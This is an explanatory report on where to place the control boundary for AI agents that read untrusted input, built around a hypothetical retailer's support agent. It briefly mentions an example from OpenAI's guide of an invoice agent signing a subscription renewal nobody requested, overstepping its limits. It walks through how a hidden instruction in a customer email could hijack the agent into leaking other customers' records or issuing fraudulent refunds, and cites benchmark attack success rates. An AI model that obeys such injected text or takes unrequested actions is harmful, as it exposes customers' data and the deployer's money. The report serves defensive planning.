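# Where to place the control boundary for AI agents that process untrusted input

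## What is a control boundary, and why does untrusted input make its place matter?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools to pursue a goal. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, it can search a database, change a record, send a message or pay someone. Companies use agents to write code, process invoices and answer customers. Much of that work involves reading emails, web pages and documents written by people outside the company. Untrusted input is any content the agent reads that an attacker could have written or altered. It causes trouble because a language model may treat an instruction inside an email as if it came from the agent's owner.

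A company that wants such an agent must decide who runs its parts. It can run the agent on systems it controls, buy it as a service and examine the supplier, or divide it between the two. The location of the servers is a poor guide to this choice, and the easiest way to see why is to follow a single email through an agent.

### One email, from arrival to refund

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI support agent to read 10,000 customer emails a month. The agent can look up any of 200,000 customer records, draft replies and issue refunds. At first, its replies and refunds go out without staff checking them.

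A customer emails a retailer to say that her kettle arrived cracked and to ask for a refund. The retailer's mail server accepts the message, and the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, collects it. The harness builds a prompt from the retailer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the text of the email. It sends the prompt to the model, which may well run on a supplier's computers. The model returns text, in this case a tool call, which is a structured request to look up the order linked to the customer's address.

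At this point nothing has accessed the customer database. The harness passes the call to a lookup tool, which runs in the execution environment (the machine, container or sandbox that holds the agent's code and tools). The tool presents a credential to the database, the database returns the record, and the harness adds it to the prompt and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a call to the refund tool for £40 on this order. The refund tool presents its own credential to the payment system, which issues the refund. One more call to the model produces an apology, which a mail tool sends.

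In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) describes the general agent loop: plan, select a tool, execute it, update the state, and repeat until the goal is met or the budget runs out. The harness coordinates this loop but does not isolate anything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, stresses that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

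### How an email becomes an order

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads. If the agent follows them, the attacker has hijacked it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, a user types the malicious text into the system. In indirect injection, the system retrieves the text from a web page, a document or a tool's output. An attack emailed to the support agent is indirect, and the attacker needs only the help desk's address to send it.

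The weakness comes from the way prompts work. Developers label the parts of a prompt with roles, such as "system" for the owner's instructions and "user" for what a user types, and train models to give some roles priority over others. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper adapted from the AI company Perplexity's advice to the US standards agency NIST, explains that software turns these labels into special markers and flattens everything into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. No mechanism inside the model prevents a low-priority passage from steering the output, so the roles remain "a learned convention rather than a hard security guarantee". The email's position can make matters worse, because it comes last in the support agent's prompt and models give extra weight to recent text.

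Older software had a version of this problem called SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Willison (2025) says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after it. Programmers can mostly prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for the data.

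Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into saying something that embarrasses its maker. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both as the model supplier's problem. That would be a mistake for the retailer, because an attacker can use prompt injection to spend the retailer's money.

An attacker could hijack the support agent by emailing an ordinary complaint about a late parcel and adding a passage meant for the model, perhaps in white type on a white background. The harness places the whole email in the prompt. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, it outputs a call to look up other customers' records. The lookup tool holds a valid credential, so the database returns them. The harness adds the records to the prompt, the model includes them in its draft reply, and the mail tool sends the draft to the attacker. A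 different passage could produce a refund for goods that the attacker received and intends to keep. Neither attack requires breaking into the mail server, the database or the payment system, which all work as designed.

Li and colleagues grant that newer models resist such passages better, but nobody can promise that they will resist every time. How much criminals use the method is harder to say. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which the attack worked, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, which SC Media ran as sponsored content for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar concedes that the best-known cases are still researchers' demonstrations. He also cites an April 2026 Google study that found injections on public web pages and a 32% rise in malicious ones over about three months. Sophos has products to sell, and the figure counts attempts,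 not thefts. Still, a help desk that opens every stranger's email should expect to receive some malicious injections.

### Who can change, inspect and stop it?

The hijack can be stopped where the harness builds the prompt, where a tool accepts a call, or where the payment system accepts a credential, but someone has to put a check there and confirm that it stays in place. The control boundary encloses the components whose permissions the organisation itself can set, enforce, inspect and withdraw.

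OpenAI uses "control boundary" more narrowly, to mean the rule that limits an action. For an employee the rule is an approval policy, for conventional software it is a set of fixed validation rules, and for an agent it is authority tied to the task plus independent approval. The wider sense is more useful for deciding where to place the boundary, because it also covers who can write or remove the rule.

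The control boundary is easy to confuse with other boundaries, such as the network perimeter, which marks where traffic enters. The retailer's perimeter lets the attacker's email through because a help desk has to accept mail from strangers.

A trust boundary marks where the level of trust changes. Dehghantanha draws one where outside content enters the model's context and another where the model's output reaches the tools, reasoning that a model is, in security terms, an "untrusted code generator". The support agent has both boundaries no matter who operates it, but the company that runs the harness, whether the retailer or a supplier, chooses what checks to put there.

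Legal responsibility concerns who must answer for the result. OpenAI's guide says that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. This view benefits OpenAI as a supplier, and contracts and courts may divide responsibility differently, but the retailer's customers will probably agree with it. The retailer may therefore have to answer for a refund it had no technical means of stopping.

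Finding the control boundary means asking who can change, inspect and stop each component, and these may be different parties. If the retailer installs a supplier's agent software on its own server, it can unplug the machine, cut its network connection and take away its credentials. But it cannot change the code, may not be able to read it, and will receive whatever the supplier puts in the next update. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may gain write access after an update. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, observed that when a manufacturer maintains the software, the buyer has no way to certify that it contains no hidden "trap doors". The retailer's control boundary therefore runs around the software, because the retailer controls what the software can reach but not what it does with that access, which is up to the supplier.

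Now suppose the retailer writes its own harness and runs it on rented cloud machines. The retailer can rewrite the harness at any time, read all its logs, shut it down and cancel its credentials, so the harness is inside the control boundary. The cloud layer beneath it is outside, because the provider can suspend the account or suffer a breach that the retailer never sees. For most purposes, this retailer has more control over its agent than the one running the supplier's software in its own server room.

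OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Killing the harness may leave a valid token with the payment service, and cancelling the token does not halt a refund already under way. A retailer that can press a stop button on a supplier's dashboard, but cannot cancel the credentials behind it, may therefore be able to stop the agent without revoking its authority.

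### Older ideas the question rests on

Computer security researchers faced most of this problem long before language models. Anderson's panel was asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The usual defence was a barrier around the machine and its users, which was useless against a malicious user who already had legitimate access. The panel favoured a **reference monitor**, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to test completely. For the support agent, a natural place for this check is in front of the payment system, where a short piece of ordinary code can compare each refund with the order and a limit. The model itself cannot do this job, because it is too large to test completely and an email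 can change what it does. Anderson faulted a Honeywell operating system partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test in full, and large language models have billions of parameters.

**Least privilege** means giving every program and user only the permissions the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, chiefly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. To handle the kettle email, the agent needed only one customer record and permission to refund one order. Access to the other 199,999 records during that task is useful only to an attacker. Li and colleagues caution that the principle needs adapting for agents, whose behaviour shifts as they work. That is a serious difficulty for a general-purpose assistant, which may need almost any permission next, but less of one for a help desk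 agent, whose jobs hardly vary.

The term **confused deputy** comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user gave the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler wrote over it and the billing information was lost. The compiler held authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to specify which it was using.

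The support agent is in the same position: its credentials come from the retailer, and the wording of its tasks comes from whoever writes in. Hardy's solution was to make the program specify which authority it was using each time it wrote a file. A model cannot do this reliably because it cannot reliably tell whose text led to which step, so the tools have to keep the authorities separate. For instance, a lookup tool could take the customer's identity from the mail system's check on the sender and ignore any name the model supplies.

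### What a hijacked agent can reach

A hijack can turn into data theft when an agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The support agent has all three, since it has access to 200,000 records, receives emails from strangers and has a mail tool. Removing the mail tool might not be enough, because data can also leak when an agent loads an image from an attacker's server or offers a link for someone to click.

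The Frontier Model Forum suggests breaking the combination by accepting email only from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. It admits that each restriction may make the agent less useful. A help desk cannot limit itself to trusted senders, so the retailer would have to restrict the agent's access to data or its outgoing mail.

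The trifecta leaves out money, since a fraudulent refund need not reveal anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, which draws on Willison's idea and on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser, is broader. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
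- it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The support agent has all of them, so it fails. The retailer could bring it closer to compliance by splitting the work between two sessions. One would read the email and fill in a form that accepts only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The other, which would never see the email, would look up the order and pay.

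Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically". That is fair for harms that need all three properties, but some harms need only one or two. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can cancel deliveries, but has no access to private data, complies with the rule on a narrow reading of "sensitive systems". One malicious email could still make it cancel many deliveries.

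Neither test depends on who runs the agent, and the combination of capabilities is dangerous on anyone's server. The placement of the control boundary affects who can remove a capability and who can verify that it is gone. Willison reports that suppliers promptly fixed almost all the exploits on his list, usually by closing the route through which data escaped. Suppliers cannot do this for customers who combine tools themselves, so a retailer that assembles its own agent becomes responsible for closing those routes.

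OpenAI defines terms for assessing the exposure. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. Its blast radius is the harm that a mistaken or hijacked agent can still do after all enforced controls have acted. The guide also defines the "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

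With no checks in place, the support agent's reachable surface covers 200,000 records, the payment system and any email address in the world, and its blast radius is about as large. If the lookup tool returns only the sender's own record, a hijacking email exposes only the attacker's own data. Requiring a person to approve every reply gives only partial protection. OpenAI discusses a very similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Approval can stop the message, but by then the agent has already read sensitive records, which might still leave by other permitted paths.

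Blast radius also includes the harm an agent can do by mistake, without an attacker. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The rules may allow the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An approval step for new commitments would catch the payment whether the agent was mistaken or hijacked.

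The Frontier Model Forum says the same injection may do little to an agent with narrow permissions in a tight sandbox but a great deal to one with broad access to files and stored credentials. McKerchar recommends that security teams assume the attacker already controls the model and rely on controls outside it. If he is right, the retailer should care most about who holds those controls.

### Run it, vet it or divide it

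The retailer can run the agent itself, as an enterprise-managed agent, and keep the harness, the execution environment and the credentials on systems it controls, even if it calls the model over a supplier's API. It can then place a check at every step of the kettle email's path except inside the model, see what happened at each step, and shut any of them off. It also has to build, patch and monitor all of this. Li and colleagues expect on-premises agents to be less exposed to the network but more exposed to insiders and bad configuration. They cite a 2026 flaw in a locally run agent that let an attacker execute code after a single click, without any misbehaviour by a model.

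Or the retailer can buy a platform-managed agent, where a supplier runs the harness and platform and the retailer configures them. According to OpenAI, the supplier then takes on much of the responsibility for infrastructure, service security and keeping customers separate from one another. This may well be the safer choice for a retailer without security engineers, because a large supplier can afford specialists and can learn from an attack on one customer how to protect the rest. The retailer still decides which records the agent may see and what it may do without approval, but it relies on vetting for what happens inside the platform. Vetting means examining the supplier, before and during use, through documents, tests, contract terms and reports.

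The remaining choice is a hybrid agent, in which a supplier runs the harness and the tools execute on systems the retailer controls. The supplier's harness can request a refund, but the retailer's own code accepts or refuses it. OpenAI notes that a connector on the customer's side (here, the retailer's) stays under the customer's management even when a remote agent initiates the request. The retailer thus keeps control over refunds without having to run the agent loop. But because the agent spans two organisations, any customer record that the lookup tool returns to the harness leaves the retailer's systems, and after an incident each side may hold only part of the evidence.

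## Which parts of an agent can an organisation run itself?

An agent has several parts, and a company can place most of them separately, so choosing whether to run an agent, buy it or divide it involves several decisions. A retailer that calls its support agent "in-house" may mean that it owns the server where the refund tool runs, the software that writes the prompts, or the computers that run the model. In each case, a different set of parties could read a customer's emails.

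### Eight parts to place

The retailer could run each of these parts itself or leave it to a supplier:

- Model inference is the computation that turns a prompt into text. It needs expensive hardware, and many developers allow it only on their own computers or on those of a cloud partner.
- The harness runs the agent's loop.
- Memory is what the agent keeps between steps and between emails, such as the conversation so far or a note that a customer has complained before.
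- The execution environment is where the tools run.
- Tools and connectors do the work, in this case the lookups, refunds and replies.
- Credentials are the keys that the database and the payment system accept.
- Policy checks allow a tool call, refuse it or hold it for approval, for instance when a refund exceeds £100.
- Logs record what the agent read, requested and did.

Suppliers already sell agents that can be split into these parts. *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a service in which the harness runs separately from the sandbox. A log of every model call, tool call and result connects the two.

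Some parts determine who can read the customers' text, and others determine who can stop an action. The harness assembles the prompt and the model processes it, so whoever runs either one receives every email and record that goes into the prompt. The execution environment, the credentials and the policy checks control whether a requested action takes effect, so whoever runs them can refuse a refund. A retailer can therefore make the final decision on every refund while a supplier receives every email.

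### Five arrangements

In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI sorts agents by who manages the agent, its execution environment and its harness. It names two kinds of deployment, enterprise-managed and platform-managed. OpenAI treats hybrid execution as a type of harness rather than a third kind of deployment, but this report gives it a separate column because the responsibilities differ enough to list separately.

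The guide comes from a company that sells access to models, and every arrangement in it includes a model provider. A company can also run an open-weight model itself. The developer of such a model publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone with suitable hardware can use it. At the other extreme, many companies will never choose an agent platform, because their agent arrives as a feature of software they already rent. The table covers all five cases and shows who runs each part for the retailer.

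| Part | Built into a bought application | Platform-managed | Hybrid | Enterprise-managed | Wholly in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference | Supplier, or another company it pays | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Retailer |
| Harness | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Retailer | Retailer |
| Memory | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Retailer | Retailer |
| Execution environment | Supplier | Supplier | Retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
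| Tools and connectors | Supplier; retailer switches them on | Supplier, plus any the retailer adds | Mostly retailer | Retailer | Retailer |
| Credentials | Supplier | Mostly supplier | Split | Retailer | Retailer |
| Policy checks | Supplier; retailer adjusts settings | Supplier; retailer adjusts settings | Split | Retailer | Retailer |
| Logs | Supplier | Supplier | Each side has some | Retailer; supplier may log model calls | Retailer |
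| Customer text that reaches a supplier | Emails, and often the whole customer file | Emails and the records the agent looks up | Emails and the records the agent looks up | Whatever the retailer puts in the prompt | None through the model |

The table simplifies the policy row. If the retailer runs its own payment system, it can enforce a refund limit there in any of the five arrangements.

Suppose the retailer's help desk software comes with an agent. The software already holds the customers' emails, so switching on the agent may send the seller little new data. But the seller may pass the text to a second company that runs the model. The retailer also has to connect the software to its customer records and payment system. If the connector copies the customer file in advance, all 200,000 records leave the retailer's systems, rather than only those the agent needs.

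On a platform, the retailer designs the agent and the supplier runs it. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a typical division of work. The customer chooses the model, the standing instructions and the tools, while Anthropic runs the loop and, by default, provides the sandbox. Anthropic stores the conversation history, the state of the sandbox and the agent's outputs, and the customer can delete sessions through the API. The support agent's copies of the kettle email, the customer's record and the draft apology therefore all stay with Anthropic until the retailer deletes them.

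Organisations can easily misjudge who is responsible for credentials. According to OpenAI, a platform that stores them must protect them and enforce the access they give, but the customer must limit that access and test that the limits work. So if the retailer hands over a payment key that can refund any order, a hijacked agent can refund any order even when the supplier has done its part by guarding the key perfectly.

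In the enterprise-managed arrangement, the model supplier usually receives the same email and order details, because the model needs them to decide on the refund. But here the retailer's own code assembles the prompt, so it can leave out the customer's phone number and home address.

### One lookup in a hybrid agent

Anthropic introduced a detailed example of the hybrid arrangement in May 2026. With what it calls self-hosted sandboxes, the agent loop stays at Anthropic and the tools run on the customer's machines. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the technical documentation, describes a queue and a worker, which is a small program on the customer's own infrastructure. For the kettle email, the sequence would be:

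1. The retailer's software opens a session at Anthropic and sends the text of the email.
2. Anthropic puts the session in a queue. The worker on the retailer's server, which regularly asks the queue for work, claims it.
3. The worker downloads the agent's skills (files with instructions or code for particular jobs) and any stored memory.
4. At Anthropic, the harness sends the prompt to Claude, and the model outputs a request to look up the order.
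5. The worker runs the lookup on the retailer's server, using the retailer's credential, and the database returns the record.
6. The worker posts the record back to Anthropic, where the harness adds it to the prompt and calls the model again.

The refund then takes the same route. Anthropic's computers never connect to the database, and the retailer can put its own check at step 5, before the lookup or the refund runs. As a crude but effective stop, the retailer can also disconnect every worker, so that new sessions wait in the queue and none of the workers' tools run.

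The worker gives a hijacked agent a new target, the machine the worker runs on. Anthropic tells customers to keep their main API key off that machine because the agent's tool calls could read it. The worker uses a separate key for its queue instead.

### How the tunnel works

A remote agent can also reach private systems without a worker, through the other product from May 2026. This is a tunnel for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this format. The retailer might have one in front of its order database, behind a firewall that blocks outside connections.

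The tunnel gets around this by having the retailer open the connection. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, the customer runs a connector program from the network company Cloudflare, which makes an outbound connection to Cloudflare's network. Anthropic sends its requests back along that connection. A proxy, also run by the customer, decrypts each request, checks that its destination is in an allowed range of addresses and passes it to the right MCP server. The tunnel does not log in to the server, so the server can require its own authorisation.

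Two layers of encryption protect the traffic. The outer layer authenticates Anthropic and Cloudflare to each other, and the inner layer runs from Anthropic's computers to the retailer's proxy. Cloudflare therefore cannot read the requests or results, but it can see the network address of the retailer's machine, the timing of each connection and the volume of data. On a busy help desk, this reveals roughly when customers complain, which is unlikely to trouble most retailers.

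Unlike opening the firewall, using the tunnel leaves no port for strangers on the internet to attack. But the tunnel cannot distinguish good requests from bad ones. If a malicious email hijacks the agent, the agent's lookup request still comes from Anthropic, correctly encrypted, through the connection that the retailer opened, so only the MCP server or something behind it can reject the request.

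The tunnel and the sandbox are independent, so an agent in Anthropic's sandbox can use a tunnel, and an agent in a self-hosted sandbox can do without one. Without a tunnel, the retailer can have its worker offer the lookup tool directly. That may be the better choice for now, because Anthropic labels the tunnels a research preview, makes no commitment on uptime or support, and says it may withdraw them at any time. Self-hosted sandboxes are further along, but they were still in beta in late November 2026.

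### Do the files stay inside?

Anthropic's May announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, told customers that sensitive files and data "stay within your enterprise perimeter" and that "files and repositories don't leave". InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces MCP Tunnels for Private Agent Access to Internal Systems* listed better control over where data resides among the benefits, while The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* repeated the claim about files and attributed it to the company.

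Anthropic is more careful in its technical documentation, where it states that tool inputs and outputs "still flow" to its side, because the model's next step depends on the results. Both statements can be true only of a file that the agent never opens. Once the agent reads a file, the text it reads becomes a tool result and goes to Anthropic. The original stays on the retailer's disk, but that does little to address a concern about who sees the contents.

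The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* recommended the product for agents that work on "data that cannot leave your network boundary", although it also said that tool outputs went to Anthropic. A retailer whose contracts forbid customer records from leaving its network could have breached those contracts by following this advice. The page no longer includes the recommendation.

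The amount of data that leaves the organisation depends mostly on the lookup tool. At 10,000 emails a month and one record per email, the support agent sends Anthropic at most 10,000 of the 200,000 records each month, or 5%. Anthropic receives every field the tool returns, whether that is a full purchase history and home address or only the order number, date, price and delivery status. A malicious email could increase the number of records sent. If it hijacks the agent and makes it request 5,000 records, all of them go to Anthropic, even if a later check blocks the outgoing reply.

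Anthropic also keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and it stores the skills and the memory. For this reason the hybrid product does not qualify for the company's zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep prompts and responses after processing them. The product also does not qualify for use with health data covered by the US law HIPAA. A pharmacy chain with the same help desk might have to rule it out for that reason alone.

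"Self-hosted" can also mislead because the sandbox need not be on the customer's own servers. Customers can rent one from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. In Cloudflare's *Claude Managed Agents*, the loop runs at Anthropic and the tools run in the customer's Cloudflare account. A retailer that chooses this moves its tools from one supplier to another. It may gain control over the network rules, but it then has two companies to vet.

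### What the other large suppliers offer

OpenAI also has a tunnel. Inerciatech's *MCP Tunnels* (2026), a personal blog post, describes it as a client program that the customer runs and that connects outward to OpenAI's API. The program can also make web requests to internal services that have no MCP server, as long as the customer lists the permitted targets.

OpenAI's customers can also run the tools on their own systems by building the agent themselves. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that OpenAI added local execution to its developer toolkit, the Agents SDK, in April 2026. It argues that Anthropic's product differed from OpenAI's sandboxes by running the agent loop on the supplier's systems and the tools on the customer's. The tunnel seems to narrow that difference, since it lets a remote OpenAI service call private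 tools.

Google hosts the sandbox in its managed service. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, the sandbox can reach only public internet addresses by default, and its tokens cover only the storage folders that the customer attaches. These limits are sensible for a platform-managed agent, but the retailer would need another route to a private order database.

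Amazon and Microsoft host Anthropic's Claude and sell access to it through Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. Amazon's cloud can also run the sandboxes. A retailer that already keeps its customer database with Amazon might prefer Amazon for this, because the records would go to a company that already stores them.

An organisation that chooses where its model requests go can still end up sending session content to the agent's vendor. Companies can run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on their own machines and send the model requests to Bedrock or Google. Anthropic's documentation for that set-up warns that session content goes to Anthropic in both cases. A reviewer therefore has to check the harness's traffic as well as the model's.

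### When the harness moves in as well

On 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in which the customer runs the harness and sandboxes and keeps the credentials and session history. Customers have to request access through their account team. When self-hosted sandboxes came out in May, The Decoder pointed out that a fully on-premises deployment was impossible, but that is now only partly true.

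This turns the hybrid agent into an enterprise-managed one. In the kettle example, the queue, the transcript and the loop would all be on the retailer's servers. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), an article from a German trade site, says that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs. The model still runs outside the retailer's servers, so each call sends the conversation so far, including tool inputs and outputs, to whichever provider the customer has chosen.

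*Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) compares Anthropic's announcement with the documentation, although Vonk had not run the beta. He found that the phrase "inside your security perimeter" in the announcement's title is accurate for everything except the model calls. An allowlist can restrict which websites the agent visits, but not the text sent to the model. Vonk calls that text the agent's "entire working memory", which is a fair description because the prompt contains every file and web page the agent has read so far.

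He also found two defaults that a buyer could easily miss. If the customer calls Claude directly through Anthropic, each call carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, and no setting turns them off. The identifiers contain no names or content, and the server does not send them to other providers.

The other default matters more for a help desk. When a safety filter declines a request, another, possibly weaker, Claude model may answer instead, and nothing alerts the customer. An email that triggers the filter is perhaps more likely than most to be an attack, so the retailer should probably turn off this fallback and send such emails to staff.

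As with any supplier's software it runs on its own server, the retailer relies on the supplier's documentation to know what the program does by default, but it can also read the transcripts in its own database. A retailer that writes its own harness doesn't need to rely on a supplier's documentation for this, but it has to maintain the harness itself.

KIberblick reports that the beta lacks some functions, including scheduled runs and the ready-made skills for Word and PDF files, and that customers must set up their existing agents again on the new server. The agent's command line has all the rights of the worker that runs it, so the container around the worker provides the isolation. Agents at different levels of trust need separate installations. For example, a retailer could not safely run an agent that reads strangers' emails on the same installation as one that prepares the payroll.

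### What the model supplier keeps

Even if the retailer runs its own harness, what happens to a prompt after the model answers depends on the contract and the model. UA.News' *Anthropic lets businesses store AI data on own servers*, which relays a report by Engadget, says that Anthropic began requiring all prompts and responses to be kept for 30 days when it released new Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Anthropic said this was to prevent misuse, and corporate customers objected. It did not apply the rule to its latest Opus model, so two retailers with identical harnesses could leave different records with Anthropic if they use different models.

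Anthropic has since offered a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which went into public beta in November 2026. The customer stores the prompts and responses in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and automated systems scan them for suspicious patterns. Anthropic says that neither its staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The text still passes through the supplier's computers when the model runs and when the scanner runs.

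A zero data retention agreement reduces what a thief could later steal from the supplier, but the supplier still receives the email, and the customer has to take the deletion largely on trust. That may be enough for text that isn't sensitive, such as complaints about kettles, but it would not satisfy a company whose rules forbid any outsider to process the text at all.

### What only an in-house model removes

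The only option left for such a company is to run an open-weight model on hardware it controls. The emails, records and drafts then move only between the retailer's own machines, so no model supplier receives the prompts or tool results. None of the other four arrangements can offer this. If the retailer rents the hardware, the cloud provider still operates the machines that hold the text, so "wholly in-house" is strictly true only of computers the retailer owns or fully manages.

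Running the model in-house keeps the supplier from reading the text, but some customer data still leaves the organisation. The apology goes to the customer's mail provider, and the refund details go to the payment company. A hijacked agent can also still email a customer's record to an attacker.

In exchange, the retailer gives up every model whose developer keeps the weights private, including Claude, which customers can use only through Anthropic or its cloud partners. It also gives up the supplier's monitoring, such as scans for attacks spread over many requests, and has to build its own or go without.

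The best open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, but general rankings are a poor guide to how much accuracy this retailer would lose by using an open one, because matching a complaint to an order and drafting an apology is much easier than repairing a large program. The retailer could measure the loss by testing both models on 500 old emails for which staff have already decided the right outcome. If the closed model handled 485 correctly and the open one 470, the difference would be 3 percentage points, or about 300 more mistakes a month at the help desk's volume. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those mistakes staff would catch and how badly the retailer needs to keep the text to itself.

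A retailer that finds the price too high can instead reduce what it sends. In the enterprise-managed arrangement, its harness can replace names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders before each model call and restore them in the reply. This works well for the database records, where each item has its own field, but less well for the emails, because a customer may mention her illness, her neighbour's name or her bank details anywhere in the text, and software that looks for them will miss some.

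## Is an agent harder to hijack when it runs in-house?

Moving the support agent from a supplier's servers to the retailer's own changes who can read its prompts. But if the harness still calls the same model with the same instructions and the same email, the model receives the same tokens, so a passage that hijacks the agent at the supplier will hijack it just as often in-house.

Location alone therefore gives no protection against injection. But a company that moves an agent usually changes other things too. The retailer may lose the supplier's filters around the model, add its own, or switch models, and any of these changes can make the agent easier or harder to hijack.

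The choice of model can greatly affect how easily an agent is hijacked. In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) tested several undefended models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 everyday tasks, such as banking and booking travel, and 629 injection attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded 51% of the time against Qwen3-Coder and 8% of the time against Kimi-K2.5, both open-weight models. A retailer that runs a model in-house to keep its customers' emails private could therefore choose one that is about six times as easy to hijack as another it could have used.

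### How well do models resist now?

A published attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests, which often used fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

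Since then, suppliers have begun to train their models against automated attackers. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model it rewards for finding injections that work. In OpenAI's test on the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. A model that withstands human testers may therefore still be vulnerable to an automated attacker that can try thousands of wordings.

Training with the GPT-Red approach seems to have made GPT-6 Astra harder to hijack, at least for this kind of attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in tests built on GPT-Red, so about 0.21% succeeded. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 3.77%, about 18 times as high. Astra's score partly reflects how well it learned to resist a kind of attack it had trained on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection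 Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the earlier figures measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a working product. The same limit applies to the newer figures.

The best recent source for comparing suppliers is a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the July results. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, they succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own model did best, and the results predate Astra. Still, the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to dismiss.

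Anthropic's results in its own software look better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This result is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if attackers could succeed in 2% of such scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

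### What happens when attackers keep trying?

An attacker can send the help desk as many emails as he likes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 attempts, that chance is 63% if *p* is 1% and 9.5% if *p* is 0.1%.

The 1% figure is plausible. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that attacks succeeded 1% of the time in an Anthropic test with an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques.

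Suppose that 50 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly emails contain an injection and that each injection has a 0.2% chance of working, as in the single-attempt result for Opus 5. The chance of at least one hijack is then 9.5% in any month and 70% over a year.

But the measured results show that real attempts are not independent. The table's Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

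| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strongest attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
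| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

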